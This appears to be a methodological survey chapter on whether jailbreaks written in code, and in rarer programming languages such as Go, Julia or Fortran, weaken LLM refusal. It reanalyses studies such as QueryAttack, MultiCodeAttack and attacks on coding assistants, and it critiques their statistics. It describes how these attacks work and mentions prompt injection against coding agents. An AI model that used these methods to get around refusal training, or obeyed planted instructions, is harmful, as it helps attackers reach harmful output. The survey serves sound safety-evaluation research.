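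Models' internal representations suggest that recognition of harm carries over only partly between human languages. *Low-Resource Safety Failures* reports that a direction representing harm in high-resource languages still separates harmful from harmless requests in low-resource ones, but the signal is weaker and often fails to trigger refusal. Artificially strengthening the signal restored many refusals. By contrast, in two of the same models, the code attack that Chua and colleagues tested left almost no harm signal by the end of the prompt. If Python already removes most of the signal, switching to Fortran can't weaken it much further.

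English words inside programs should also reduce the effect of a language's rarity. A fully translated Zulu request contains little or no English, but a Fortran program may include an English phrase in a comment or a string (text the program stores as data). In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested which part of a request matters most by translating either the instruction or the harmful content into Spanish or Chinese. In three of four comparisons on Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek, refusal was about five points lower when the harmful content was translated than when the instruction was. None of these differences remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The gap was a clearer 13.7 points for Spanish on Mistral Small 4, while GPT-5.4-mini refused at least 97% of requests in every version.

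Models may therefore still refuse some requests when the harmful phrase is left in English, whatever language surrounds it. The evidence is limited because Spanish and Chinese are not rare and the harmful content was usually longer than the instruction. An attack that breaks up the English phrase would remove this protection in Python as well as in Fortran.

People also use human and programming languages differently. Zulu speakers ask chatbots for advice and explanations, so developers have a reason to collect examples of refusals in Zulu. Hardly anyone asks for prose by writing a program, so refusals of such requests may be scarce even in Python, which would narrow the gap between Python and Fortran.

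The logic attack is the closest parallel to this in the research on human languages. Atil and colleagues kept the notation fixed and translated only the names inside it. Across ten languages, GPT-4o's rate of harmful answers rose from 3–8% for plain requests to 44–65% for requests in logic. The languages' resource levels made little difference by comparison. The attack also told the model that it was working on formal semantics, so the notation may not account for the whole increase. Still, the result suggests that switching from prose to code is more likely to cause a large drop in refusals than switching from Python to Fortran.

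A successful jailbreak written in code could be more harmful than one in a rare human language, because a model can answer a Fortran request in English, the language it writes best. Models tend to reply to a Zulu request in Zulu, and Yong and colleagues found such answers less detailed than those from an English jailbreak.

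## Experiments that change only the programming language

The most direct way to test the claim is to give one model the same harmful requests in programs that differ only in their programming language. Since every prompt is code, the code format can't explain a difference in success, and if each version gets one attempt, neither can extra attempts. A handful of studies have come close to this design, but nearly all of them compare languages with plenty of public code, such as Python, Java, C++ and Go.

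### Python, C++ and Go

Ren and colleagues made an early comparison of this kind using 50 of the usual 520 requests, a subset with few near-duplicates. They wrote their attack in Python with the mildest encoding, which leaves the English request intact, and had GPT-4 convert the program into C++ and Go. They then tested each version once on four models.

With 50 requests, a single answer moves the success rate by two points, so the results need margins of error. *Hidden in the Comments* (2026), a study of attacks that lead models to write insecure code, uses the Wilson interval, which works well for small samples. For a success rate p over n requests, the limits of the interval are

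(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Claude-2 answered 12 of the 50 requests in Python, so p is 0.24 and the limits come to 14% and 37%. The table applies the same formula to the other rates.

| Carrier language | GPT-4-1106 | 95% interval | Claude-2 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 12% | 6–24% | 24% | 14–37% |
| C++ | 16% | 8–29% | 72% | 58–83% |
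| Go | 40% | 28–54% | 74% | 60–84% |

Ren and colleagues conclude that refusal carries over less well to less popular programming languages. They cite three public code collections in which Go has a much smaller share than Python or C++. The GPT-4-1106 results fit this conclusion, with similarly low attack success rates in Python and C++ and a much higher rate in Go. The gap between Go and C++ is 24 points, with an interval of 6 to 40 points obtained by combining the two Wilson intervals.

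On Claude-2, however, the C++ result was close to the Go result. The model answered one more request in Go than in C++, but 24 more in C++ than in Python, a gap of 48 points with an interval from 29 to 62. If models answered more requests in less popular languages, C++ would have been close to Python on both models. Ren and colleagues single out the rise from 24% in Python to 74% in Go as their example. That rise is too large to be chance, but nearly all of it also appears in C++, a language with ample public code.

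The other two models add little evidence because both complied so often in Python that a rarer language could hardly raise the rate. GPT-3.5 answered 90–92% of the requests and Claude-1 answered 92–96%, so the largest gap between languages was two requests.

Claude-2's refusal training may have included harmful requests written in Python but few in other programming languages. Its refusals would then depend on which languages the developers chose to include, and a jailbreak prompt written in C++ could work as well as one written in Go, even though C++ is more popular.

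The three programs may also have differed in more than their language. Ren and colleagues used one program design per language and inserted each request into it. If GPT-4's conversion made the C++ program slightly clearer, or worded a comment differently, the change would affect all 50 answers. The intervals account for variation from the choice of requests but not from the choice of program. Variation between programs could be large, since changing only the encoding affected Claude-2 more than changing the language did.

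A sample of 50 can also miss real differences. When the true rates are near 50%, a comparison of two languages has about an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 28 points and will usually miss a gap of 10. The same requests were tested in all three languages, so comparing the answers request by request would be more sensitive, but the paper gives only totals.

### Nine styles of query

In *Making Them a Malicious Database*, Zou, Xiao and colleagues (2025) used an attack called QueryAttack to compare more languages. The attack treats the model as a database, breaks a harmful request into a few parts and places them in a short query. The researchers wrote nine versions of the query: seven imitate programming languages (C, C++, C#, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go), one imitates the database language SQL, and one has the form of a URL.

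These experiments test language more narrowly than full programs would, because the query borrows only a few keywords from the language being tested, such as Java. The prompt also usually explains the format in English with examples, so a model can find the request without following any program logic. Misreading is therefore an unlikely cause of failure.

Zou and colleagues compared the nine styles on four models by average harmfulness score and refusal rate. The style made no significant difference to the average score on GPT-4-1106, Gemini 1.5 Flash and a DeepSeek chat model. On Llama-3.1-70B, the SQL and URL styles scored noticeably lower because the model refused them more often.

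Zou and colleagues suggest that the SQL and web-address styles are closest in structure to natural language and so are more likely to trigger existing defences. If so, a style's distance from natural language would matter more than how rare the programming language is, as seemed to be the case in the comparison of Python encodings. The explanation is plausible for SQL, whose commands read somewhat like English sentences, but less convincing for web addresses, which hardly resemble sentences. The researchers did not measure how close each style is to natural language.

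The lack of a difference on the other three models also deserves some caution, because equal averages can hide unequal success rates, as in the invented scores in the opening section. But if refusal weakened steadily as languages became rarer, the model should still have refused Go less often than Python, and Zou and colleagues report no such pattern.

### The same attack on eight models

The largest comparison appeared a year later, when Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *MultiCodeAttack*, reran QueryAttack as a baseline for their own attack, which searches across languages. They tested all nine styles with 520 requests on eight models. They counted a harmfulness score of 4 or 5 as a success, whereas Zou and colleagues had required a 5, so the two sets of success rates are not directly comparable. The nine styles can still be compared with each other within the rerun.

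| Model | Lowest of nine rates | Highest of nine rates | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.77% | 68.46% | 53 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-7B | 19.62% | 70.77% | 51 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 32.50% | 69.42% | 37 |
| GPT-3.5 | 41.15% | 76.73% | 36 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 30.00% | 65.19% | 35 |
| Qwen3-14B | 76.73% | 90.96% | 14 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 94.81% | 98.65% | 4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.77% | 99.23% | 3 |

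The larger gaps are too big to be explained by chance. With 520 requests, the Wilson intervals for GPT-4o's two extremes are 13–19% and 64–72%. The true uncertainty is somewhat greater because some of the requests are near-duplicates and so not independent, but it is still far smaller than the gap of about 50 points. On Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3-32B, the attack succeeded almost every time in every style, so those results show only that no style protected these two models.

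The ranking of the styles by success rate differs between models. On GPT-4o, the URL style had the highest success rate and JavaScript the lowest, while on DeepSeek-Coder-7B their positions were reversed. Agreement across all eight models is weak, with a Kendall's W of about 0.24, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings.

A language's popularity can't easily account for such reversals. JavaScript is one of the most common languages in public code, and any large training set contains a great deal of it. Rarity could explain both results only if JavaScript were unusually common in GPT-4o's training data and unusually rare in DeepSeek-Coder's. The URL results also count against Zou and colleagues' explanation for Llama-3.1-70B. If URLs trigger refusals because they resemble prose, they should not be the most successful style on GPT-4o and Qwen3-14B.

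### Popularity and the order of the languages

Four of the nine styles imitate languages whose shares of the StarCoder2 training data were given earlier. That data is only a proxy for the eight tested models' training data, but the shares differ enough for a rough comparison. The last column shows the number of models on which each language had the highest success rate of the four.

| Carrier language | StarCoder2 training data (GB) | Average success over eight models | Models on which it ranked first |
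|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 199.68 | 72.6% | 1 |
| Python | 191.61 | 72.3% | 2 |
| C | 114.92 | 67.1% | 3 |
| Go | 25.83 | 70.4% | 2 |

If rarity weakened refusal, Go should usually rank first. It ranked first on two of the eight models, the number expected if the order were random. No model produced the full order expected from rarity, which is Go, C, Python and then Java. Among all nine styles, C++, Java and Python had the three highest averages, and all three are very common languages.

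A direct comparison of Go and Python leads to the same conclusion. Go had the higher rate on GPT-4o and DeepSeek-Coder-7B and the lower rate on the other six models. Most of the differences are small, but Go led by 7.5 points on DeepSeek-Coder-7B, and Python led by eight or nine on GPT-3.5 and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The nine-style results from Sun and colleagues don't show that models are often less safe in less common languages, a view for which they cite earlier work by Ren and colleagues.

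The results also do not show the extra protection against Python prompts that might explain the Claude-2 figures. Python did not have the lowest rate of the nine languages on any model. Either later developers did not give Python special attention, or Claude-2's pattern depended more on the particular programs GPT-4 wrote.

### Language or program design?

In the same rerun, Sun and colleagues tested a second older attack, using all three of Ren and colleagues' encodings on the same eight models. Every program was in Python, yet the three encodings' success rates differed by 14 to 57 points, depending on the model. The rates for the nine query styles differed by 3 to 53 points. Changing an attack's design within one language can therefore matter about as much as changing the language.

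A comparison with one design per language cannot separate the effect of the language from the effect of the design. The query styles place the parts of a request in different constructs, because each language has its own usual way of storing, printing and returning text. GPT-4o's low rate for JavaScript could therefore come from the language or from the particular lines of code used to represent it. Testing several independently written versions per language would separate these explanations. If results varied as much between versions in the same language as they did between languages, the language itself would explain little.

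The second attack also weakens a result from the earlier comparison of encodings. In Ren and colleagues' tests, average success rose steadily as the Python programs became less like prose. In the rerun, the averages for the same three encodings were 41%, 43% and 40%. Both results can be correct because the models were mostly different, but distance from prose does not seem to predict success any more reliably than rarity does.

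Small changes in the English around a program can have similarly large effects. *CodeMimicry* (Liang, Huang and Chen, 2026) varied the short instruction that accompanied its code prompts on GPT-4o. The success rate was 90% with the original instruction, 72% with a paraphrase, and 32–40% with three versions that shortened the instruction or omitted some or all of it. A researcher who translated a program into another language and slightly reworded its instructions could easily attribute the effect of the rewording to the programming language.

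The rerun also differs from the original QueryAttack experiment in other ways. Zou and colleagues reported 91% success on GPT-4o with their most successful style, while Sun and colleagues found at most 68%, even with a looser rule for counting a success. Zou and colleagues set the models' temperature, which controls randomness in the answers, to zero, while Sun and colleagues used the default settings for GPT-4o. The two groups may also have tested different versions of the model, and a ranking of languages measured on one version may not hold after the next update.

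### Go and Python in coding assistants

Coding assistants, which suggest the next lines as a programmer types, combine a language model with filters and other processing, so a harmful suggestion has to get past more than the model's refusal training. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested two of these assistants, GitHub Copilot and Amazon Q, in *Security Attacks on LLM-based Code Completion Tools*.

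The study used 80 harmful requests, 20 in each of four categories, and two forms of attack. The simpler form keeps the request together, while the more complex one spreads it across the program. The study ran both attacks mainly in Python, then repeated them in Go, which users of such tools write less often and probably makes up less of the tools' training data.

| Tool and form of attack | Python | Go | Difference in points | 95% interval for the difference |
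|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot, simple | 99.4% | 98.8% | −0.6 | −6 to +5 |
| Copilot, complex | 41.3% | 50.6% | +9.3 | −6 to +24 |
| Amazon Q, simple | 46.3% | 71.3% | +25.0 | +10 to +39 |
| Amazon Q, complex | 22.3% | 31.9% | +9.6 | −4 to +23 |

Cheng and colleagues write that Go raised the success rate for both tools and both forms of attack, but their table shows increases in only three of the four cases. In the fourth, the simple attack on Copilot, the rate fell by 0.6 points. This fall means little because the attack already succeeded almost every time in Python, which left little room for an increase.

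Only one of those increases is clearly larger than chance would produce. The intervals in the table treat the 80 requests as the sample, because repeated answers to one request are not independent evidence about other requests. This makes the intervals somewhat too wide if the repeats reduced the noise. The number of repeats is uncertain. Cheng and colleagues describe five trials, which would give 400 answers per rate, but no whole number of successes out of 400 rounds to 99.4%. That rate would fit 159 successes in 160 answers, which is what two trials would give.

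The 25-point increase on Amazon Q is the best evidence from a deployed product that the programming language can matter, but it is unclear which part of the product was responsible. The model might refuse less often in Go than in Python, or a filter might recognise suspicious Python more reliably than suspicious Go. The researchers noticed that Amazon Q often cut its suggestions short when a request was sexual, which suggests that filtering affects its results.

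The wording of the prompt again had a larger effect than the language. When Cheng and colleagues removed one small element from the simple attack in Python, its success rate fell from 99.4% to 7.5% on Copilot and from 46.3% to 5.0% on Amazon Q. A fair comparison of two languages therefore depends heavily on that element working equally well in both. The study also compared only two languages, so even a consistent advantage for Go could be due to some feature of Go other than its rarity.

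The tests of coding assistants, together with the results on Claude-2 and GPT-4-1106, explain why people came to believe that models refuse less reliably in less popular programming languages. In both 2024 studies, jailbreak prompts in Go worked at least as well as those in Python wherever the results could differ. In the later rerun, which tested more models with a different attack, Python was ahead more often than Go.

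### Julia, Rust and the untested languages

More recent comparisons include a few less familiar languages. Liang and colleagues tested Python, Java, Go and Julia. Julia, a language for scientific computing, is probably the rarest in any of these comparisons. Their attack uses a second language model to write each harmful request into realistic, unfinished code. If the tested model refuses, the second model revises the prompt, with a limit of five attempts. They compared the languages using 50 requests and one tested model, Llama-3.3-70B.

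| Carrier language | Attack success rate | Average number of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 98% | 1.18 |
| Julia | 98% | 1.44 |
| Go | 96% | 1.58 |
| Java | 98% | 1.58 |

The success rates are too close to 100% to show any advantage for a rare language. The number of attempts is more informative, since it can vary even when nearly every request eventually succeeds. Prompts in Python needed the fewest attempts, the opposite of what would be expected if models were less likely to refuse prompts in rare languages.

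Liang and colleagues attribute Python's lead to its dominance in training data, which fits the idea of a completion habit. But Java has about as much public code as Python, and it needed as many attempts as Go and more than Julia. The second model may also have written more convincing prompts in Python than in the other languages, in which case the difference reflects the attacker's skill rather than the tested model's refusals.

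*CARI* (2026) compares Rust with other languages in an attack on coding agents, which write and run programs on a user's behalf. The attack hides malicious instructions in the output that an agent reads while it works. Its average success rate was 94.3% in Python projects, 94.5% in Rust, 94.7% in Go and 95.9% in Java. The study attributes the vulnerability mainly to the way agents work rather than to any particular language.

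*EVOMAL* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about agents that build and reuse their own tools. Its experiment translated the planted malicious tools from Python into Bash and JavaScript while keeping the model and tasks the same. The attack still worked, so restricting an agent to one supposedly safer language would not stop it.

Neither agent study measures refusal coverage. In both, the user asks for something harmless, and the attack succeeds if the agent trusts material it should not. A model could refuse every harmful request written in Rust and still follow instructions planted in a Rust project.

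*Smoke and Mirrors* (2025) reports success rates by the language of the malicious software that its prompts request, but this is not a controlled comparison because the requests also differ between languages. PHP had the highest rate, 100%, but its tasks may have been easier to get past refusal. The Java group contained only one task of the kind the study used. The rates are also grouped by the language of the answer, not the carrier language.

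No published study appears to have tested the same models on one fixed set of harmful requests presented in both a common programming language and Fortran, COBOL or Haskell. Sun and colleagues included less common languages in their attack, but it also rewrites its prompts and makes repeated attempts, so even removing those languages does not isolate the effect of any single language.

The existing comparisons offer little basis for guessing how often jailbreaks would succeed in a language like Fortran. From Python to Go, success rose on some models and fell on others. A consistent rise would have made a further rise from Go to Fortran a reasonable guess, because training data drops by about the same proportion in both steps. Refusal might still weaken abruptly at some level of training data below Go's, as it did on Llama-3.1-8B between the second and third tiers of human languages. A comparison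 that stops at Go could miss this.

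## Experiments that search across many languages

MultiCodeAttack, which Sun and colleagues presented in July 2026, is an attack that automates language probing. It uses nine common languages (counting SQL and web addresses) and five less common ones, apparently including Fortran.

### How the search chooses a language

For each request, the search runs for up to eight rounds and sends up to five prompts per round, so a difficult request can take about 40 attempts. It chooses languages with a method designed for the "multi-armed bandit" problem, in which a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payouts. The gambler has to divide plays between the machine that has paid best so far and machines that have had few tries but might pay better. The search likewise favours languages that have already worked on the model under test, but still tries the others occasionally.

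This method finds successes efficiently but is poorly suited to comparing languages. A language that fails a few times early, perhaps by bad luck, gets fewer chances later. The requests also differ between languages, because one that succeeds in Python in the first round may never be tried in Fortran. Even a table of successes by language would therefore be hard to interpret, and Sun and colleagues give no separate rate for any of the five less common languages.

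### The headline results

Across eight models, the search succeeded on an average of 93.37% of 520 requests for harmful text, with rates ranging from 86.73% on GPT-3.5 to 100% on Qwen3-32B. The rate was also above 98% on o1-mini and o3-mini, which are trained to reason before answering. On a separate set of 182 requests for malicious code, the average across eleven models was 92.51%, and the lowest rate was 80.77%, on Llama-2-13B. Only answers containing harmful code counted as successes in the malicious-code test, so irrelevant answers counted as failures along with refusals.

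For harmful text, the paper compares the search with a single attempt in Python, which averaged 72.28%. The search averaged 21 points higher, partly because it can match the language to the model. An attacker who knew the most successful of the nine common languages for each model and used it once would average 79.9%, so matching accounts for less than eight points of the gap. The other 13 points come from some mixture of repeated attempts, varied prompts and the five less common languages.

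The benefit of searching also depends on the model. On Gemini 2.0 Flash, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, one attempt in the best common language came within 1.4 points of the full search. On the other five models, the full search led by 10 to 27 points.

The number of attempts can't explain every advantage of MultiCodeAttack. On Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, it succeeded far more often than two older automated searches that write their prompts in prose, and it used 4,927 queries to their 7,712 and 45,540. Because those searches use prose, the comparison shows the strength of code prompts rather than of using many programming languages. For malicious code, an older attack that uses an encoding instead of a programming language did better than MultiCodeAttack on GPT-4o (96.70% to 92.86%) and Gemini 2.0 Flash (92.86% to 89.01%).

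### Removing the less common languages

The paper's strongest evidence that less common languages matter is an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a method to see how much the result depends on it. Sun and colleagues removed the five less common languages and repeated the malicious-code test on three models. Each interval below combines two Wilson intervals, as in the earlier comparison of Go and C++.

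| Model | All 14 languages | Nine common languages | Drop in points | 95% interval for the drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95.60% | 82.97% | 12.6 | 6–19 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 97.80% | 93.41% | 4.4 | 0–9 |
| Llama-2-13B | 80.77% | 59.89% | 20.9 | 12–30 |

The drops of 23 and 38 requests for the two Llama models are too large to be explained by chance, but the drop of 8 for Qwen could be noise. The search is random, so its success rate varies from run to run. For Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, the paper's charts appear to show two rates for the same settings, 86.26% and 89.01%, a difference of five requests.

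The five languages clearly helped on the Llama models, but not necessarily because they are rare. Removing them also took away more than a third of the search's variety. The experiment lacks a control search in which five languages in wider use, such as PHP and Ruby, replace the rare ones. Variety would explain the drop if success then returned to its original level, and rarity would be the better explanation if it stayed low.

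Variety among common languages can have a large effect even without rare ones. Zou and colleagues compared their most successful query style with all nine of their styles combined, none of which imitates a rare language. On Llama-3.1-8B, the success rate rose from 65.78% to 88.89%, a larger gain than the five rare languages brought on the same model. Because the temperature was set to zero, repeating a prompt would have produced almost the same answer, so the gain must have come mainly from differences between the prompts. The comparison with the rare languages is limited, however, because going from one style to nine adds much more variety than going from nine to fourteen, and because the requests were for text rather than code.

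On GPT-4o, the nine common styles together reached a success rate of 96.35%, slightly above the 95.19% that MultiCodeAttack achieved on the same 520 requests with all fourteen languages. Zou and colleagues also used the stricter definition of success. The comparison is rough, because the same query styles did much worse when Sun and colleagues reran them. But it shows that common languages can sometimes match the success rate of the full search.

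The ablation also tested the search without varying its prompts. Success fell to 77.47% on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and 40.66% on Llama-2-13B, much lower than without the rare languages, but only to 92.86% on Llama-3.1-8B. For Llama-3.1-8B, the extra languages evidently contributed something that new versions of prompts in the common languages did not. This is the study's best evidence that adding languages has its own effect, although adding five common languages might have worked just as well.

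With the preference for successful languages turned off, the search succeeded on three fewer requests on Llama-3.1-8B, seven fewer on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and 21 fewer on Llama-2-13B. The preference apparently made little difference on Llama-3.1-8B, the model on which rare languages mattered most relative to the other parts of the search. It should have been valuable if one rare language had worked far better than all the others. One possible reason for the small effect is that 40 attempts are enough to try most of the languages even without the preference.

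The ablation covers only requests for malicious code. Sun and colleagues do not report how many of the additional failures were refusals, and some may have been incomplete or irrelevant answers. The drop in success therefore does not directly measure a difference in refusal rates.

### How the study chose its rare languages

Sun and colleagues chose the less common languages by asking a language model to name five, excluding the nine already in use, that were probably underrepresented in its own training data. They did not use counts of public code. The model that named the languages was GPT-4o according to an appendix, but the model under test according to another passage. If GPT-4o chose them all, the list reflects at best its own training data, which may differ from that of Llama or Qwen. If each model chose its own, the three models in the ablation may have been tested on different languages,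 in which case their results would not measure the same change.

In either case, a language model can't look up how much Fortran it was trained on, so it can only give a plausible answer, based partly on what people have written about how widely each language is used. That may be enough to identify Fortran as less common than Python, but it isn't a measurement. Nobody checked the answers against a public collection such as The Stack v2, and readers can't check them either because the paper doesn't list the five languages.

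The label "less common" also covers a wide range. The Stack v2 has about eighteen times as many Fortran files as COBOL files, and a model might read one much better than the other. Without the names of the five languages, readers cannot test whether success rose with rarity or whether one moderately rare language produced most of the gain.

A language model also wrote the starting programs in the less common languages, and some of them may have had more effective designs than the programs in common languages. The tests on Python showed that changing an attack's design within one language can affect its success as much as changing the language.

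### The Fortran example

The paper describes one successful attack in a named rare language. Gemini 2.0 Flash received a Fortran prompt requesting malicious software and answered with a Python program, so it had to read Fortran but not write it.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes finding an example of bad behaviour, which it calls an "existence proof", from measuring how often the behaviour occurs. The Fortran case is an existence proof. It shows that a harmful request in Fortran can succeed, but not that it succeeds more often than the same request in Python.

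Gemini 2.0 Flash is also a poor model for showing that a rare language was necessary, because in the text tests it answered about 95–99% of the requests in each of the nine common languages. Those rates don't apply directly to the Fortran case, which involved malicious code, and the paper gives no result for the same request in Python. The example would be much stronger evidence if the model had refused that request in twenty Python attempts and then answered it repeatedly in Fortran.

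### What a second language adds

GPT-4o's results in Python and Java illustrate how success accumulates across languages. Of the 520 text requests, 63.65% succeeded in one attempt in Python and 51.54% in one attempt in Java. Sun and colleagues report that 72.30% succeeded in at least one of the two. If success in one language were independent of success in the other, the combined rate would be

1 − (1 − 0.6365)(1 − 0.5154) = 0.824

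or 82.4%. The actual rate was ten points lower because the two languages often succeeded on the same requests. The percentages imply the following counts.

| | Java succeeded | Java failed |
|---|---|---|
| Python succeeded | 223 | 108 |
| Python failed | 45 | 144 |

Java succeeded on 67% of the requests that had succeeded in Python, but on only 24% of those that had failed. This gap is expected if some requests get past refusal more easily than others in any language. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* found large differences of this kind in repeated jailbreak attempts on 159 requests. These differences make average success over many requests grow more slowly with more attempts than the formula for a single request predicts.

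Adding Java raised the number of successful requests by 45, or 8.7 percentage points, over Python alone. A second attempt in Python might have produced some of that gain, because GPT-4o ran at its default settings, under which the same prompt can produce different answers. If every request had the same 63.65% chance of success in Python, at least one of two independent attempts would succeed for 86.8% of requests. If the answers never changed, a second attempt would add nothing. The real result would probably lie between these extremes.

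To match Java, a second Python attempt would have to succeed on 45 of the 189 requests that failed the first time, or about 24%. The paper does not report the success rate of second attempts. The shortfall from 82.4% does not show that changing language is useless, since repeated attempts in Python would also face the same difficult requests. Even a single attempt in the most successful common style on GPT-4o reached 68.46%, within four points of Python and Java together.

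### Repeated attempts in one language

Each prompt is another chance to succeed, so a search across fourteen languages should be compared with the same number of attempts in one language rather than with a single Python prompt.

Chouldechova and colleagues show that unequal numbers of attempts can badly distort a comparison. An earlier study reported 89% success for its own method and 31% for a rival on the same model, but its own method could draw on 392 answers per request and the rival only one. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing a medical treatment's two-year survival rate with the standard treatment's three-year rate.

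Simply repeating a request can rival elaborate attacks. In the same work, Llama 2 7B received each of 160 ordinary requests 50 times, at a high temperature that made its answers vary widely. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer was judged harmful. An earlier study of 17 jailbreak methods reported 88% for the best method on this model and less than 60% for most others, although the two studies used different judges. Some of the requests were barely harmful, so 83% overstates how easily Llama 2 gives dangerous answers. Even so, a search across languages has to beat this kind of baseline.

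Using several programming languages might help a search even if none of them has weaker refusal on average. Another experiment by Chouldechova and colleagues, in which they raised the temperature of two Llama 2 models, suggests why. The average success rate of a single answer stayed near 20%, except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 answers rose considerably. Some requests had become less likely to succeed, while others had gone from almost no chance to a small one, which is enough when there are 49 attempts. Similarly, a request that nearly always fails in Python might have a small chance in Fortran, and the reverse might be true of another request.

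Repetition is effective with code prompts too. *Depth, Not Breadth* reports that a fixed code prompt for each request succeeded on about half of single attempts on three undefended open models, and on 95–97% of the requests within 100 attempts. In its first experiments, most repeated attempts were effectively identical because they used temperature zero and a fixed random seed. A fair single-language baseline needs enough variation between attempts, from either the model's sampling or different versions of the prompt.

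The number of attempts also affects such a comparison. He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, gave eleven attacks the same number of calls to the model under test. After five calls to Llama-3.1-8B, an automated prose search led a method that makes random changes to the prompt by 60.5% to 43.5%. After 100 calls, the random method led by 96.0% to 91.5%. Nguyen and colleagues also reversed one attack's 32-point lead over another by changing the number and arrangement of attempts. Rare languages might therefore help in the first few attempts and make no difference after 40, or the reverse. Reporting success after each attempt would show either pattern.

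The number of attempts affects MultiCodeAttack's success rate. With all fourteen languages available, Sun and colleagues raised the limit on Qwen2.5-Coder-14B from three rounds to eight, and success on malicious-code requests rose by about 15 points, from 71.43% to 86.26%. Removing the five rare languages had a similar effect on Llama-3.1-8B. Raising the limit from eight rounds to thirteen brought no further improvement.

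Three versions of the search, each limited to 40 attempts, would separate the explanations. One would use only Python, with varied prompts, another would use fourteen common languages, and the last would use the original mixture of nine common and five rare languages. If the fourteen common languages did better than Python alone, the difference would measure the effect of language variety. If the original mixture did better still, that would be better evidence that rarity matters, provided the prompts in the rare languages were no better designed. If Python alone did as well as the other two versions, the search's success would be due to repeated and varied attempts rather than to language probing.

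Such a test also needs a model on which success in common languages is well below 100%, which makes newer models more suitable. He and colleagues tried eight ready-made versions of the code attack by Ren and colleagues. On Llama-3.1-8B, one version succeeded on 62% of requests, and at least one of the eight succeeded on 95.5%. The same eight together succeeded on only 33% of requests on GPT-5 and 11% each on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, although the requests and the judge were different. All three models have since been superseded, but success rates that low still leave room to detect a large gain from rare languages.

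## Which languages safety tests cover and how far scores can be compared

Developers seldom publish the language mix of their refusal training, so the evidence on coverage comes mainly from tests. Most standard test sets are in English prose, and those that include code mainly use common programming languages. Researchers also choose different requests and score answers by different rules, so success rates from two papers rarely measure the same thing.

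### Languages in the main test sets

*Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (Young and Moody, 2026) reviews thirteen public sets of prompts that request malicious code, ranging from 100 to 12,662 prompts each. The table covers six of them. The details for AdvBench, CyberSecEval, RedCode and JAWS-Bench come from the review, and a dash means the review doesn't give the information.

| Test set | Prompts | Carrier | Language of the answer | Results by language |
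|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench (2023) | 520 | prose | mostly prose | – |
| CyberSecEval (2023–24) | 1,000 in the first version | prose | – | – |
| RMCBench (2024) | 473 | prose (282), code in nine languages (191) | code | yes |
| RedCode (2024) | 4,210 | prose and code | Python and Bash in 4,050 cases | – |
| MOCHA (2025) | about 10,500 | English prose | usually unspecified, otherwise mostly Python | no |
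| JAWS-Bench (2025) | 464 | prose and code | nine languages in one part | – |

Ren, Zou, Sun and their colleagues all used the 520 requests in AdvBench. AdvBench contains no programs, so researchers who use it to test code have to write their own, and the programming languages covered depend on the attack.

*RMCBench* (Chen, Ning and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to testing how refusal varies with the carrier language. It uses malicious programs from 392 GitHub projects, written in nine languages, including Python, Java and C++. In 191 of the prompts, a model has to complete one of these programs or translate it into another language. Each project had at least 200 stars, a requirement that favours languages with many users.

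They report that the programming language of the malicious code affected refusal. But these are real programs in their original languages, so a difference in refusal between Java and Python may reflect what the programs do rather than the language they are written in.

Chen and colleagues tested eleven models, which refused 40.4% of the prose requests and 11.5% of the requests that contained code. The gap suggests that code weakens refusal, but wording had a similar effect within the prose requests. Models refused 60.8% of those that used an explicitly malicious term and 28.4% of those that only described what the software should do. The task also mattered, as models refused 15.4% of requests to complete malicious code and 7.3% of requests to translate it.

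RedCode's results suggest the opposite. It tests agents that can run code, presenting risky operations both in prose and as code. According to Young and Moody, agents rejected the prose versions less often than the code versions. Code's effect on refusal may depend on whether the harm is visible, since RedCode's programs show the risky operation openly, whereas a jailbreak written in code usually disguises it.

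*MOCHA* (Wahed, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) contains only English prompts. About 69.9% of them name no programming language for the answer, 24.8% name Python, 2.3% Shell and 2.0% JavaScript. All other languages together account for about 1%, or roughly 100 prompts. Wahed and colleagues did not ask for any particular language when they had a model write the prompts, so the skew toward Python came from the model. *MOCHA* also serves as training data, which makes it a rare public example of the language mix in refusal training. If companies generate their own refusal examples in a similar way, Python probably dominates those too.

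Two follow-up papers sort prompts by what they request instead of by carrier language. *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (2026) separates requests for working code from requests for security knowledge in a set of 1,554 prompts. *Code as a Weapon* (2026) extends this distinction to more existing test sets, including RedCode.

### Inferring coverage from behaviour

Liang and colleagues call mismatched generalisation in code "safety generalization lag". They argue, much as Wei and colleagues did, that refusal falls further behind as models improve, because safety training still uses mostly prose.

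Liang and colleagues' evidence is their attack's high success rate on eight commercial models and an analysis of Llama-3-8B. Inside that model, successful attack prompts resembled harmless code and showed little of the activity associated with refusal. They did not have the companies' training data, and the same results could occur if the training included many refusals in code but none that resembled this attack. The attack also worked about equally well in all four programming languages they tried, so any lag in safety training seems to affect code in general.

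A high success rate in Fortran would therefore say little about coverage of Fortran without a comparable score in Python.

### Different requests, different scores

The same model can score very differently depending on the test set. Wahed and colleagues measured how often models refused coding requests from several public test sets. The table shows the results for two of the models.

| Source of the requests | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B |
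|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 97.2% | 100.0% |
| HarmBench | 77.3% | 90.9% |
| MaliciousGPT | 22.2% | 95.6% |
| MOCHA | 20.5% | 49.0% |
| RMCBench | 12.9% | 66.4% |

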